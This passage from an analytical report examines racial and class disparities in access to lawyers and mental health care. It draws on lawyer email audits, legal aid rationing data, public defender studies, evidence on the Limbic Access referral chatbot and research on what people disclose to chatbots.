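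Men got replies to 18 of their 48 emails (37.5%) and women to 11 of 48 (23%). Elizabeth Chambliss, who reviewed the work for Jotwell, calls this difference significant, but a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12. The income figure made little difference overall, though a higher one seemed to help men and hurt women. Lawyers answered only 16% of women who gave the higher income, compared with 50% of White men. Each of those groups had just 24 emails, so the percentages represent only four replies and 12.

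In a second experiment, Libgober sent a shorter email, with almost no detail about the case, to 899 Florida lawyers in small firms who handled criminal, divorce or personal injury cases. Of these lawyers, 393 were Black. The senders' names fell into six levels, from almost certainly White to almost certainly Black, which he set using Florida's voter file and an online survey that asked people to guess the race behind each name.

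The client's apparent race had no detectable effect in any kind of practice. Reply rates did differ by the lawyer's race, with Black lawyers answering 34.1% of all emails and White lawyers 25.4%. Women got slightly more replies than men this time (31.2% against 26.5%), and higher income again appeared to lower women's reply rate, but neither result was significant.

Libgober then sent the Florida email to the California lawyers and the California email to Florida's criminal lawyers. The table compares these results with his original ones.

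| Lawyers | Email | Replies to Black names | Replies to White names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 California specialists | California | 19% | 40% |
| The same 96 | Florida | 27% | 56% |
| 97 White criminal lawyers in Florida | Florida | 29% | 23% |
| 146 White criminal lawyers in Florida | California | 22% | 15% |

California lawyers again favoured White names, while the differences in Florida were again small, in the opposite direction and not significant. The swap makes it unlikely that the wording of the emails or the choice of names explains the difference between the states.

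The swap is weaker evidence that California's lawyers discriminate, because each lawyer got a name of the same race and gender as before. If the 48 lawyers who drew Black names in the first round happened to answer little email, they would have answered little in the second round too, and the gap would have returned without any discrimination. Libgober calculates that chance would produce the combined California results less than one time in 2,000, but the calculation treats the two rounds as independent.

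Libgober had planned to write to California lawyers in batches of 96 and stop once he found a substantial effect, which he did in the first batch. Stopping then tends to overstate an effect, because a batch that shows a large gap by chance is more likely to trigger the stop. When he later wrote to the next 96 lawyers, the reply rate was only 6.25 percentage points higher for White names, which was not significant. Across both batches, White names got about 50% more replies, compared with twice as many in the first batch alone, and the p-value was 0.06. The combined result is probably the better estimate of the gap in California, and it leaves some doubt that a gap exists.

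### Busy lawyers and idle ones

Libgober attributes the difference between the states to competition. A lawyer who already has too much work can ignore a client he would rather not have without losing income, while a lawyer who is short of work would lose a fee. Florida has about 20% more lawyers per person than California, and they earn less. The California lawyers were also certified specialists, who are probably in more demand than the average small-firm lawyer in Florida. Libgober doubts that the Californians were simply more prejudiced, because in surveys White Floridians express somewhat more hostility towards Black people than White Californians do.

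The theory is plausible, but Libgober could test it only roughly. He compared Florida counties to see whether White lawyers discriminated more where lawyers were doing well. Across 16 counties, each extra dollar in lawyers' average hourly wage went with a racial gap about 1.7 percentage points wider, a result significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.1). The number of lawyers relative to all jobs is closer to what the theory describes, but it showed no clear relationship with the gap across 19 counties. Counties with high legal wages also differ from others in many ways besides competition.

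If the theory is right, preferences can most affect whom an office serves when it has more applicants than it can help, as nearly all legal aid offices do. An intake system that read enquiries faster would not add lawyers, so these offices would still have to choose among applicants.

### An audit of 24,000 injury lawyers

In a far larger audit, *Are Lawyers' Case Selection Decisions Biased?*, Frankenreiter and Livermore (2023) emailed more than 24,000 lawyers across the United States about personal injury claims. Injury lawyers usually take a share of the winnings instead of a fee, and they cover the costs of the case until it ends, so a client they all ignore may have no way to sue.

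The lawyers replied less often to people with Black or Hispanic names than to people with White names. To guard against chance findings, the researchers analysed about half of the data, publicly registered the tests they planned to run on the rest, and then ran them. The overall racial gap appeared in both halves.

Frankenreiter and Livermore report that the gap was larger than those in earlier audits of public services and smaller than those in audits of employers. In *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, an audit of more than 19,000 offices, staff answered 72% of emails from senders with White names and almost 4 percentage points fewer from senders with Black names, a relative drop of about 5%. In Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 employment audit, employers called back about 10% of applicants with White names and 6.5% of those with Black names, a relative drop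 of about a third. If these two well-known studies are typical, injury lawyers reply between 5% and a third less often to people with Black or Hispanic names. The drop of more than half in Libgober's first batch looks exceptional by comparison.

Most of the gap came from lawyers' favourable treatment of White women. White men got barely more replies than Black or Hispanic men in the first half of the data, and their larger lead in the second half was not significant. An office that checked its replies by race alone could therefore miss that the advantage went mainly to White women. In California, by contrast, White men did best.

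In the first half of the data, lawyers whose own names are more common among White Americans seemed to account for much of the preference for White clients. The registered test on the second half did not confirm this, although an analysis of both halves together still gave some support for it.

### Dislike or guesswork

Neither Libgober nor Frankenreiter and Livermore could establish whether lawyers acted on a preference (taste-based discrimination) or used the client's name to guess at something else (statistical discrimination).

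Libgober chose three kinds of practice in Florida to distinguish statistical discrimination from other kinds. A criminal client pays out of pocket, so a lawyer might use race to guess at ability to pay. In an injury case the money comes from the other side, but a lawyer might worry that jurors would be prejudiced against a Black client. In a divorce neither worry matters much, since judges usually decide the case and the couple's shared assets can cover the fee. Lawyers who were guessing should therefore have discriminated more in some kinds of practice than in others. The Florida lawyers did not discriminate in any of the three. Libgober counts the lack of difference against statistical discrimination, but a test that found no discrimination cannot explain why lawyers elsewhere discriminate.

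The income figure in the California email is better evidence. A lawyer who uses race to guess how much money a client has should pay attention when the client states an income, and on the whole the lawyers did not. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* examines a problem that weakens even this evidence. In an email audit, recipients see some cues before they open the message and others only afterwards. Libgober's senders had addresses such as Latoya-Jackson, visible in the inbox, while their incomes appeared only in the text, so a lawyer who deleted the message unread could react to race but not to income.

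Frankenreiter and Livermore argue that if White lawyers favour White clients more than other lawyers in similar places do, the expected value of claims in a given area cannot be the whole explanation. Their argument rests on that difference between lawyers, a finding that failed its registered test. Even if the finding holds, they note that it could reflect either taste-based discrimination or ill-informed beliefs about other groups, and lawyers who act on such beliefs are still guessing about the client, though inaccurately.

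The evidence therefore leans against accurate guesses about money as the explanation, but it does not show that dislike is the cause. The cause matters for intake design because better information about each client reduces guessing but not dislike. To guard against dislike, an office would have to hide the client's name until it had decided. The American Bar Association's model rule against discrimination does not cover the choice of clients.

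### Income limits and the shortage of legal aid

Class affects access to a lawyer more openly than race does, since private lawyers charge fees and legal aid offices have income limits. The main figures come from the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which Congress created in 1974 and which funds 129 legal aid organisations. LSC's *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026) gives the 2026 income limits for help as $19,950 for a single person and $41,250 for a family of four. People who earn slightly more may still be unable to afford a lawyer. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026) notes that middle-class people, who make up 52% of adults, would almost certainly not get a free one.

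Legal Services Corporation's *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022) found that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affect their lives. This figure, the corporation's best known and still its newest estimate, is based on a 2021 survey of more than 5,000 adults. It measures a shortage of help among low-income people, not the disparity between them and richer people, who also go without help, though less often.

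Much of the class gap arises before anyone reaches intake. The survey compared people below 125% of the federal poverty level with people at or above 400% of it.

| | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Sought legal help for a problem with substantial impact | 25% | 32% |
| Confident of finding and affording a lawyer | 45% | 73% |
| Believe they can use the civil legal system to enforce their rights | 39% | 59% |

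Poorer people sought no legal help for three-quarters of their serious problems, and almost half of those who did not seek help for a problem gave cost as a reason. Changing the intake questions cannot help people who never make contact.

Legal Services Corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027* reports that the offices turn away 1.8 million eligible applicants each year, or 49%. Of the people the offices do help, 29% get full representation and the rest get advice or brief services. Only about 15% of eligible applicants therefore get a lawyer who takes on the whole case.

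### How legal aid offices ration help

The Legal Services Corporation's (LSC) *Reports from the Field* explains why offices turn people away. For four weeks in October 2021, LSC-funded offices tracked about 147,000 eligible problems that people brought to them. They gave no help with 49% of these problems, and at that rate would give no help with about 938,000 a year. The 2027 budget request uses the same percentage but applies it to people instead of problems.

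| Reason for giving no help | Share | Problems a year, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the office's priorities | 52% | 488,000 |
| Within the priorities, but no money to serve it | 18% | 169,000 |
| Lost contact with the applicant, or a similar difficulty | 30% | 281,000 |

Better intake could help the third group most. The offices hoped to help these people but lost them before they could, and LSC says that more follow-up would have kept some of them. But if a system kept all of them, the offices would have 281,000 more problems a year to handle with the same number of lawyers, so some of those problems would move into the second row of the table. The count also leaves out everyone who gave up before staff decided whether they were eligible. To find out whether a new system loses fewer people, an office therefore needs to count from the first call or click.

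Offices refuse cases more often because of their priorities than for any other reason. Each office sets its own priorities, which often favour housing and family safety because those problems do the most damage. These rules can affect groups differently even when staff apply them identically. If one group in a county mostly faces eviction and another mostly faces debt collectors, an office that puts evictions first will serve the first group more. Whether that is a disparity depends on whether evictions are the greater need.

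Funders also influence which clients an office accepts. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Case Acceptance Guidelines* lists grants that let the office take clients above its usual income limit, and it gives extra priority to cases within a project on opioid addiction. Two tenants with the same eviction notice may get different answers because only one qualifies under a grant. Staff can also take cases outside the priorities in an emergency.

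Applicants often cannot see how legal services screen them. *Changing Every Wrong Door into the Right One* (2022) criticises this lack of transparency, as well as delays over conflict checks, in which an office makes sure it doesn't already represent the other side. An applicant who does not know why an office refused her cannot easily tell whether to appeal, reapply or go elsewhere. People with more education or better contacts are presumably better at working this out, which would add to the class gap, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

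LSC's figures do not show whether legal aid staff treat Black and White applicants alike, and both large audits tested private lawyers. Legal aid staff have different incentives because they do not depend on client fees, and many chose the work to serve poor people. But they also work under the kind of shortage that Libgober thinks lets lawyers act on their preferences. An office would have to check its own records to find out whether its staff treat applicants equally.

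### Whether a lawyer changes the result

Unequal access to lawyers matters less if lawyers make little difference to outcomes. Comparing people who have lawyers with people who don't is a poor way to measure that difference. Lawyers prefer cases they can win, so their clients would have done better than others even without a lawyer. Researchers can solve this problem by offering representation to a random selection of the people who qualify.

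Greiner and Pattanayak ran a trial in Massachusetts with people appealing over unemployment benefits. An offer of representation from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run office, had no statistically significant effect on whether claimants won, and it delayed their cases. Some people without an offer found a lawyer elsewhere, so the study measures the value of that office's offer, not of having a lawyer. With Jonathan Hennessy, they got a very different result in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), a trial in a Massachusetts eviction court. About two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who got only limited help.

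The value of a lawyer seems to depend on the kind of case, so an applicant who doesn't get past intake may lose very little in one kind of case and her home in another. An office that measures disparities should weight each refusal by how much a lawyer matters in that kind of case.

### Appointed lawyers and public defenders

Criminal defendants who cannot afford a lawyer have a constitutional right to one, so the question for them is how good the lawyer is. Some places employ salaried public defenders, some appoint private lawyers and pay them by the case or the hour, and many do both.

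Philadelphia used to assign about one in five poor murder defendants to public defenders, effectively at random, and the rest to appointed private lawyers. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), James Anderson and Paul Heaton found that, compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62%, and the expected time in prison by 24%. All of these defendants were poor, so the differences came from how the city provided their lawyers. Anderson and Heaton cite several causes, including the appointed lawyers' low pay and the fact that they worked in isolation while public defenders worked in teams.

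Poor defendants with court-assigned lawyers also do worse on average than defendants who hire their own. Amanda Agan, Matthew Freedman and Emily Owens examined why in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (2021), using court records from a large Texas jurisdiction where many private lawyers take both kinds of client. Differences between the two groups' cases explained part of the gap. Much of the rest was between cases handled by the same lawyer. Lawyers got worse results for clients the court assigned to them than for clients who hired them. A smaller part of the gap came from worse lawyers taking more of the assigned cases. Lawyers may put less effort into assigned cases because the pay is lower, but unrecorded differences between clients could also contribute. For example, families who can raise a fee may be better able to find witnesses.

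### Triage under heavy caseloads

Public defenders also ration their time, though they cannot turn most clients away. They decide whose case to investigate, which motions to file, and whom to advise to plead guilty. A 1973 standard allowed a defender up to 400 misdemeanours a year, or about five hours each in a 2,080-hour working year. The *National Public Defense Workload Study* (Pace et al., 2023) asked a panel of 33 experienced defence lawyers how much time a case needs. The panel recommended 248 hours for a murder case and 13.8 hours for even the less serious misdemeanours, which would limit a defender to about 150 such misdemeanours a year.

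L. Song Richardson and Phillip Atiba Goff argue in *Implicit Racial Bias in Public Defender Triage* (2013) that race affects which clients get public defenders' limited time. Like triage nurses, defenders sort cases quickly and with little information, which can let unconscious bias affect their decisions. A defender who unconsciously links Black men with crime may read ambiguous evidence as a sign of guilt and conclude that the case isn't worth investigating. There is much less evidence for this than there is on hospital triage. Richardson and Goff reason from general psychological research and do not measure how defenders divide their time.

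In *Defense Attorney Plea Recommendations and Client Race* (2011), Vanessa Edkins gave defence lawyers the same written case with either a Black or a White client and asked about plea deals. The lawyers expected and recommended harsher terms for the Black client, although they did not think him more likely to be guilty. They may have been predicting, perhaps correctly, that prosecutors would offer him a worse deal. If so, the lawyers were passing on the prosecutors' discrimination, and a client who took their advice would still accept harsher terms.

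Class also affects how clients and lawyers deal with each other. For *Privilege and Punishment* (2020), the sociologist Matthew Clair interviewed defendants and watched court hearings in the Boston area. Middle-class defendants tended to trust their lawyers and defer to them, and got more attention in return. Poor defendants, especially those who were not White, more often distrusted lawyers they had not chosen. Some studied the law themselves and pressed their lawyers to act on what they learned, but lawyers and judges often ignored or silenced them. Interviews cannot show how much this changed their sentences, but they suggest that a lawyer may treat a client's distrust as a nuisance instead of as information about what went wrong before.

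### Records that law offices lack

Studies of medical care can follow a patient from triage to pain relief because hospitals record urgency levels, drugs, times and what the doctor did. Libgober points out that lawyers keep no comparable records for researchers to use. Court records show the result of a case, but that also depends on the evidence, the judge and the other side. As a result, researchers can show with some precision that a prospective client's name affects whether an injury lawyer answers an email, but they know far less about whether the lawyer then works as hard for one client as for another.

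A single law office cannot fill this gap with its own audit, because it would need to send roughly 2,000 emails under each set of names to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 4 percentage points, such as 72% against 68%. However, before it installs an AI intake system, it can start logging every enquiry from the first contact, including abandoned ones, along with the reply time, the reason for any refusal and the hours staff later spend on the case.

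## Getting people to use the system and tell it enough

An AI intake system cannot help people who never use it, and it will sort people badly if they leave out important information. Both problems may be worse among people who already get poor service. For example, Spanish-speaking patients are less likely than English speakers to message their doctors, and poorer people are less likely to seek legal help. A system that is available at night and spares people an awkward conversation might attract some of them but discourage others.

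### A chatbot for self-referral

The best evidence that a chatbot can bring in underserved people comes from NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression in England. People can refer themselves without seeing a doctor, and about 70% of referrals in 2021 came that way, according to *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024). Many of the programme's local services use Limbic Access, a chatbot that pops up on their websites. Its maker, Limbic, says it has assessed more than 500,000 patients.

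*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that takes mental health referrals. The chatbot first checks that the person is the right age and lives in the right area, then collects the minimum information needed for a referral. The person can then submit the referral or first answer more questions about their symptoms, including standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety. About 97% of people answer at least some of these extra questions. A clinician receives the answers before assessing the patient.

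Johanna Habicht and colleagues published the main study of the chatbot's effect on referrals in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. Using data on about 129,400 patients, they compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that did not. They matched the services on number of referrals, recovery rates and waiting times, and chose only comparison services that offered an online form. They counted referrals in the three months before and after each launch. The results in the table come from *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, The Mental Elf's commentary on the study.

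| Change in referrals | Services with the chatbot | Matched services |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, as published | +15% | +6% |
| Asian and Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Nonbinary | +179% | −5% |

Referrals from all ethnic minority groups together rose by 29% in the services with the chatbot.

The published 15% increase seems to be a mistake. Referrals to the chatbot services rose 17.5%, from 30,690 to 36,070. Dividing the increase of 5,380 by the later total instead of the earlier one gives 15%. Referrals to the matched services rose 6.0%, from 30,425 to 32,240. At that rate, the chatbot services would have received about 32,500 referrals, so the chatbot may have brought in roughly 3,500 extra people in three months, or 250 per service.

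### Other explanations for the rise

Limbic's staff did much of this research, and they present it as the company's work in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, reviewed the chatbot in 2025. NICE's *Committee discussion* notes that most of the evidence came from the companies or from papers whose authors mostly had company ties. The committee did not think this invalidated the findings, but it wanted independent research.

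The services were not randomly assigned to adopt the chatbot. A service that buys one may also be trying to reach minority patients in other ways, and matching on past referrals would not remove that difference.

The nonbinary figure is the least reliable. The group is small, and a rise from 100 people to 279 across 14 services would be enough to produce it. Better recording could also explain some of the rise. If the chatbot lets people describe their gender in ways the old forms did not, a service will count more nonbinary patients even if no more of them apply. Better recording is less likely to explain the results for Asian and Black patients, because ethnicity categories are more standard and the groups are larger.

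Even if the chatbot caused the whole rise, some of the rise may have come from the chatbot's prominence rather than its AI. The chatbot appears as soon as someone opens the website, while a visitor to a comparison service might have to look for the form. A prominent ordinary form might achieve part of the same effect at less cost. Habicht and colleagues tried to isolate the AI's effect with a randomised experiment that compared their chatbot with a web form and with a chatbot without AI. Participants rated the AI chatbot highest, but they were only imagining that they needed a referral, so the experiment cannot show how many real patients would have given up on the other versions.

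The researchers also used software to sort comments from 42,332 users into themes. According to NICE's *Assessment report overview of digital front door technologies* (2025), 12.4% of people from gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human as an advantage, compared with 8.9% of men and women. Among Asian and Black users, 15.2% wrote that the process had helped them realise they needed treatment, compared with 10% of White users. These comments are weak evidence about motives because they averaged 51 characters, as The Mental Elf points out, and came only from people who had finished a referral. Sin adds that the ordinary web form involved no human either, so the absence of a human cannot by itself explain why the chatbot did better.

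Independent research supports the idea that some people want to avoid a human at this stage. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study in North West England, bisexual and gender-minority participants preferred to refer themselves because it felt anonymous and spared them judgement. A US survey, *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, found that among distressed people, only the wish to avoid the label of mental illness significantly predicted chatbot use, though the effects were small.

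The chatbot probably brought in more Asian and Black patients, since their referrals rose far faster where it was used than in the matched services. It is much less certain how large an increase another office could expect with a different chatbot and different applicants.

### From referral to recovery

A referral only puts someone in a queue. Sin warns that more referrals may just move the bottleneck to a later stage. Habicht and colleagues found no significant effect on waiting times and no sign that services carried out fewer assessments. But they had only 28 services and three months of data after each launch, so they could have missed a modest delay.

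Rollwage and colleagues studied 64,862 people at nine services run by one provider. Of these, 21,568 had come through the chatbot and the rest by telephone, web form, a doctor's referral or another route. Among those who started treatment, 21.9% of chatbot users dropped out, compared with 26.7% of the others. Among those who finished, 58% of chatbot users recovered, compared with 27.4% of the others. Recovery meant that symptoms had fallen by a set amount and ended below the clinical threshold.

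A chatbot that only handles intake is unlikely to double the recovery rate, and several signs suggest that it did not. The chatbot users were less severely ill at the start. The researchers adjusted for this only by the level of treatment each patient was assigned to, and they had no demographic data on the comparison group. That group also included patients referred by doctors. *Physical long-term conditions and the effectiveness of England's NHS Talking Therapies programme* found that, among patients with a long-term physical illness in one London borough, those who referred themselves were about 15% more likely to recover at any given point than those referred by a doctor.

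The study's own data support this. The researchers thought the chatbot helped mainly by giving clinicians better information in advance. About 3% of chatbot users did not complete the extra questions. Of the people in this group who finished treatment, 46.9% recovered, which is 12 percentage points below the chatbot users who answered everything but nearly 20 points above the comparison group. Advance information therefore explains well under half of the 31-point difference at most. Much of the rest probably reflects the kind of person who uses a chatbot, although this comparison includes only 153 people who skipped questions.

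Comparing whole services avoids part of this problem because it counts everyone, however they arrived. *Conversational AI facilitates mental health assessments* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) compares 18 services that used Limbic Access with services that did not. Recovery rose from 47.1% to 48.9% in the first group and fell from 48.3% to 46.9% in the second, a difference of 3.2 points between the two changes. If a third of patients used the chatbot, as in the earlier study, and it raised their recovery rate by 31 points, the overall rate should have risen by about 10 points. The true benefit, if there is one, is therefore probably much smaller than the comparison of individuals suggests.

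Neither study shows whether the additional minority patients recovered. *Recovery, completion and further referral after Improving Access to Psychological Therapies* (Burke, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 121,548 records from eastern England and found that, after referral, younger people and those in deprived areas were less likely to complete treatment or recover. A hospital or law office that wants to know whether intake has narrowed the gap between groups should follow each group at least until treatment or representation starts.

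NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (July 2025) allows services to use Limbic Access and a similar tool, Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, only while more evidence is collected. The studies under way or planned at the time may not be conclusive. Limbic's randomised trial compares two versions of its chatbot. Its planned study of 300,000 patients compares the chatbot with other ways of self-referring, but it is observational.

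### People a chatbot leaves out

The chatbot succeeded with ethnic minority patients, but it may not reach everyone who gets poor service. Sin points out that people with the worst symptoms, poor people and people without internet access or the skills to use it are among the least able or willing to refer themselves online. NICE heard similar concerns about older people and people with cognitive difficulties, who may abandon a referral halfway. People facing domestic violence or insecure housing, as many legal aid applicants are, may avoid digital services because they worry about confidentiality.

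Language is a barrier. One expert NICE consulted complained that the technology was not offered in other languages. Its committee also heard that translations may be poor and that a chatbot may misunderstand people who write in English as an additional language. Reading can be a barrier even for native speakers. *Virtual conversational agents versus online forms* cites research showing that medical forms often need an advanced reading level, and that patients find it easier to answer questions aloud. People who have trouble reading may do better on the telephone, or with a system that can hold a spoken conversation.

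Surveys of users tend to miss these people. In NICE's survey of 433 people who had used Talking Therapies, 82% were willing to use digital tools before an assessment. But 91% had English as their first language and all had already got into the service, so the survey is a poor guide to the views of people who never got in.

The usual remedy is to keep other routes open. NICE's committee concluded that digital tools were unlikely to disadvantage anyone if services kept several ways to refer. Other routes do let people apply, but those who can't use the digital tools may still be at a disadvantage when applicants compete for places. Suppose two groups each send an office 100 applications, and that 90 applicants in the first group and 60 in the second can use an online system. Because the system is convenient, applications from people who can use it rise by a fifth.

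| | First group | Second group | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Online system added, telephone kept | 118 | 112 | 49% |
| Online system only | 108 | 72 | 40% |

Closing the telephone line causes most of the harm to the second group. But even with the line open, that group's share of applications falls slightly, and an office that can take only a fixed number of cases would probably accept fewer people from the group than before. NHS Talking Therapies found the reverse pattern for ethnicity, so the result depends on who in a particular area is able and willing to use the system.

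The other routes must also remain as good as the new one. In the study by Rollwage and colleagues, chatbot users could book their own assessment, and they waited 15.2 days on average, compared with 17.4 for everyone else. Only those who answered all the questions could book. Chatbot users who did not finish waited 20.2 days, longer than people who had not used the chatbot. When the company asked 32 former patients to try the tool, 12 found the questions long and potentially overwhelming, and eight found them emotionally difficult. A person too unwell to finish a questionnaire may therefore wait longest. An office could avoid this by letting people book before they answer, or by having staff phone anyone who stops partway.

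### Telling a machine enough

Someone who uses the system may still leave out the fact that makes the case urgent. A randomised experiment in *Nature Medicine* shows how much this can matter. Volunteers received a description of a medical situation and consulted either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots recognised nearly every condition when given the full description directly. Yet volunteers who used a chatbot were less likely than the others to identify the right condition, and no better at choosing where to seek care, the researchers write in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*.

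Part of the problem was what the volunteers typed. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) reports that they often gave too little information for a diagnosis and that small changes in wording could change the advice dramatically. The volunteers had no real symptoms, so they may have described them less well than patients would, and the chatbots are older than today's. The researchers reply that tests of newer systems for triage have found the same problems.

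The evidence conflicts on whether people tell a machine less than they would tell a person. Older research suggests that people are more open with machines. *Developing, Implementing, and Evaluating an Artificial Intelligence–Guided Mental Health Resource Navigation Chatbot* cites studies in which patients felt more comfortable disclosing sensitive health information to a computer than to a human, and Rollwage and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to report severe symptoms digitally.

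Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues at the University of Würzburg, the Charité hospital in Berlin and elsewhere found the opposite in a 2026 study in *Nature Health*. They asked 500 people to write reports of two common complaints, an unusual headache and flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either an AI chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) gives an average length of 228.7 characters for the chatbot reports, about a tenth shorter than the 255.6 for the doctor reports. The chatbot reports were also less suitable for judging urgency, even among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

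The researchers suggest that people see little point in giving an AI detail because they expect it to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular about their case. Doubts about its ability and worries about privacy may also discourage them. As far as the university's account shows, the experiment did not test these explanations directly. A report can be a tenth shorter without omitting anything important, so the lower suitability ratings are stronger evidence of harm than the difference in length.

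The two sets of findings can both be right, because they concern different kinds of information. People who are ashamed of drinking heavily have less reason to hide it from a machine than from a nurse. Headaches aren't shameful, so reports of them are limited by effort, and people may make more effort for a reader who seems likely to understand. The form of the question could also matter. Admitting to suicidal thoughts takes courage, but a patient may only have to tick a box, whereas describing a headache in an empty box takes more writing. Users of Limbic Access also know that they are applying to see a human therapist, whereas half of the people in the Würzburg study thought they were writing only for an AI.

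If this explanation is right, people should tell an AI system more than they tell a human interviewer about sensitive subjects, but give it less detail when answering open questions about ordinary ones. Nobody seems to have tested both in one experiment. The Würzburg researchers recommend showing people examples of good descriptions and having the AI ask for missing details. People in the experiment wrote only one report, so it cannot show how much of the missing detail good follow-up questions would recover.

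An office could also tell applicants that a nurse or lawyer will read what they write, if that is true. It could show this message to a random half of applicants and compare how many of the facts that staff need appear in each half's answers.

An intake system is more likely to worsen inequality if some groups hold back more than others. If everyone writes a tenth less, the system sorts everyone less accurately, but the gap between groups may not change. People have more reason to be brief with an unfamiliar system if doctors have dismissed them before, or if they worry that a landlord or the immigration authorities might see their answers. They may also have more reason to be brief with a human stranger, so an office should compare how complete each group's answers are under the old intake and the new one.

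### Who already asks chatbots

Many people now take their questions to general-purpose chatbots before they contact any service. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to January 2026 OpenAI figures cited in *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues, 2026). Seven in ten of those conversations take place outside clinic hours. Americans send nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, and people in rural communities send about 600,000 a week about health care.

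Word In Black's *Is AI Failing Black Americans in Healthcare?* cites a national poll in which about one in three US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Use was higher among young adults and the uninsured. KFF's polling found that Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than White adults to use AI for mental health information. An entrepreneur quoted in the article says the rate for Black adults is nearly double that for White adults.

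The article also reports a much larger difference among young people. In a RAND study, Black youths were more than five times as likely as White youths to ask a chatbot for mental health advice at least once a month. Only 95 of the 1,009 respondents were Black, so the true ratio could be far smaller, and the researchers called for more research on it. They estimated that 8.2 million young people overall used AI for mental health advice, 40% more than a year earlier. More than two-thirds of the adolescents who did so had told nobody.

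For race and insurance, these figures are evidence against the worry that the people who get the worst service will use AI least. They do not show that the same people would use a hospital's or legal aid office's own system, since someone may ask ChatGPT about a rash precisely because it is not connected to any institution. There are far fewer figures by race or income for legal questions, so a legal aid office would need to ask its applicants whether they had consulted a chatbot first.

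### A second tier of service

High use among the uninsured can also be a bad sign. Some people in the poll turned to AI because they could not afford or find care. Barnhart and colleagues fear that access will split into two tiers, with some patients seeing clinicians who use AI and others having only a chatbot. They write about ChatGPT Health, which connects ChatGPT to a user's medical records, but extend the argument to similar tools.

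They argue first that the same error does more harm to people without a doctor. A chatbot might correctly tell a patient that delaying one dose carries little risk, and she might then start stretching out a medicine she cannot afford. A clinician who saw her regularly could notice this. If the chatbot treats an emergency as less urgent than it is, an insured patient may still have a doctor to call. They also argue that if a chatbot appears to meet the need, governments and insurers may feel less pressure to pay for clinics, staff and coverage.

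Barnhart and colleagues present much of this as an anticipated risk that no one has measured. But they do show that people already treat themselves when they can't get care. In one US survey they cite, 43.6% of respondents had taken antibiotics without a prescription. Their reasons included the cost of seeing a doctor and lack of transport.

The alternative to an AI intake system is often no help at all, as it is for many of the people whom legal aid offices turn away. A tenant who learns from a chatbot that she must answer a court notice within five days is better off than one who learns nothing. A lawyer might have served her better, but withholding the chatbot until every tenant can have a lawyer would not get her one.

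That reply holds only if the chatbot is better than what people would otherwise do, which for many people is a web search or a call to a relative rather than nothing. In the *Nature Medicine* experiment, volunteers who used their normal sources did at least as well as those who used chatbots. Better models may have changed that, but an office should check with its own applicants. The reply also doesn't address the political part of the objection, which is that a chatbot can help everyone who uses it and still make it easier to cut the telephone staff later.

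The objection is stronger against some systems than others. Limbic Access leads to an assessment by a clinician, so it adds a way into human care. A legal chatbot that gives a tenant a leaflet and closes her case adds no route to a lawyer, though the office may also call it intake. An office can tell which kind of system it has by recording what share of each group dealt only with the machine, and how many of those people had asked for a person. If most English speakers reach a lawyer while most Spanish speakers get the leaflet, the office has created the second tier of service, even if it now answers more people than before.

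## Choosing between fixed rules, risk scores and staff judgement

Once a patient or client has described a problem, a hospital or law office can let staff sort it, apply written rules, or use a score trained on past cases. The hopeful argument for AI intake assumes that staff discretion causes much of the gap in service between groups. Evidence from emergency departments gives this some support, but written rules can close the gap without helping anyone, and the gap can persist under a trained score.

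### Complaints that leave room for judgement

If discretion matters, gaps should be wider for complaints that a nurse has to take on the patient's word than for those that can be settled with a thermometer or a protocol. Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*, using 297,355 adult visits to one urban teaching hospital between 2016 and 2019. Nurses there sent each patient to a low-, middle- or high-acuity area under the hospital's own guidelines. The table gives adjusted odds ratios for going straight to the high-acuity area, with 95% confidence intervals. The adjustment covers age, gender, race, arrival by ambulance and how the visit ended.

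| Complaint | Black, compared with White | Hispanic, compared with White | Men, compared with women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.77 (0.67–0.88) | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) | 1.55 (1.43–1.68) |
| Shortness of breath | 0.79 (0.68–0.92) | 0.84 (0.72–0.99) | 1.27 (1.18–1.38) |
| Any pain | 0.83 (0.75–0.92) | 0.89 (0.82–0.97) | 1.58 (1.50–1.67) |
| Fever | 1.08 (0.85–1.37) | 1.00 (0.77–1.30) | 1.03 (0.91–1.18) |
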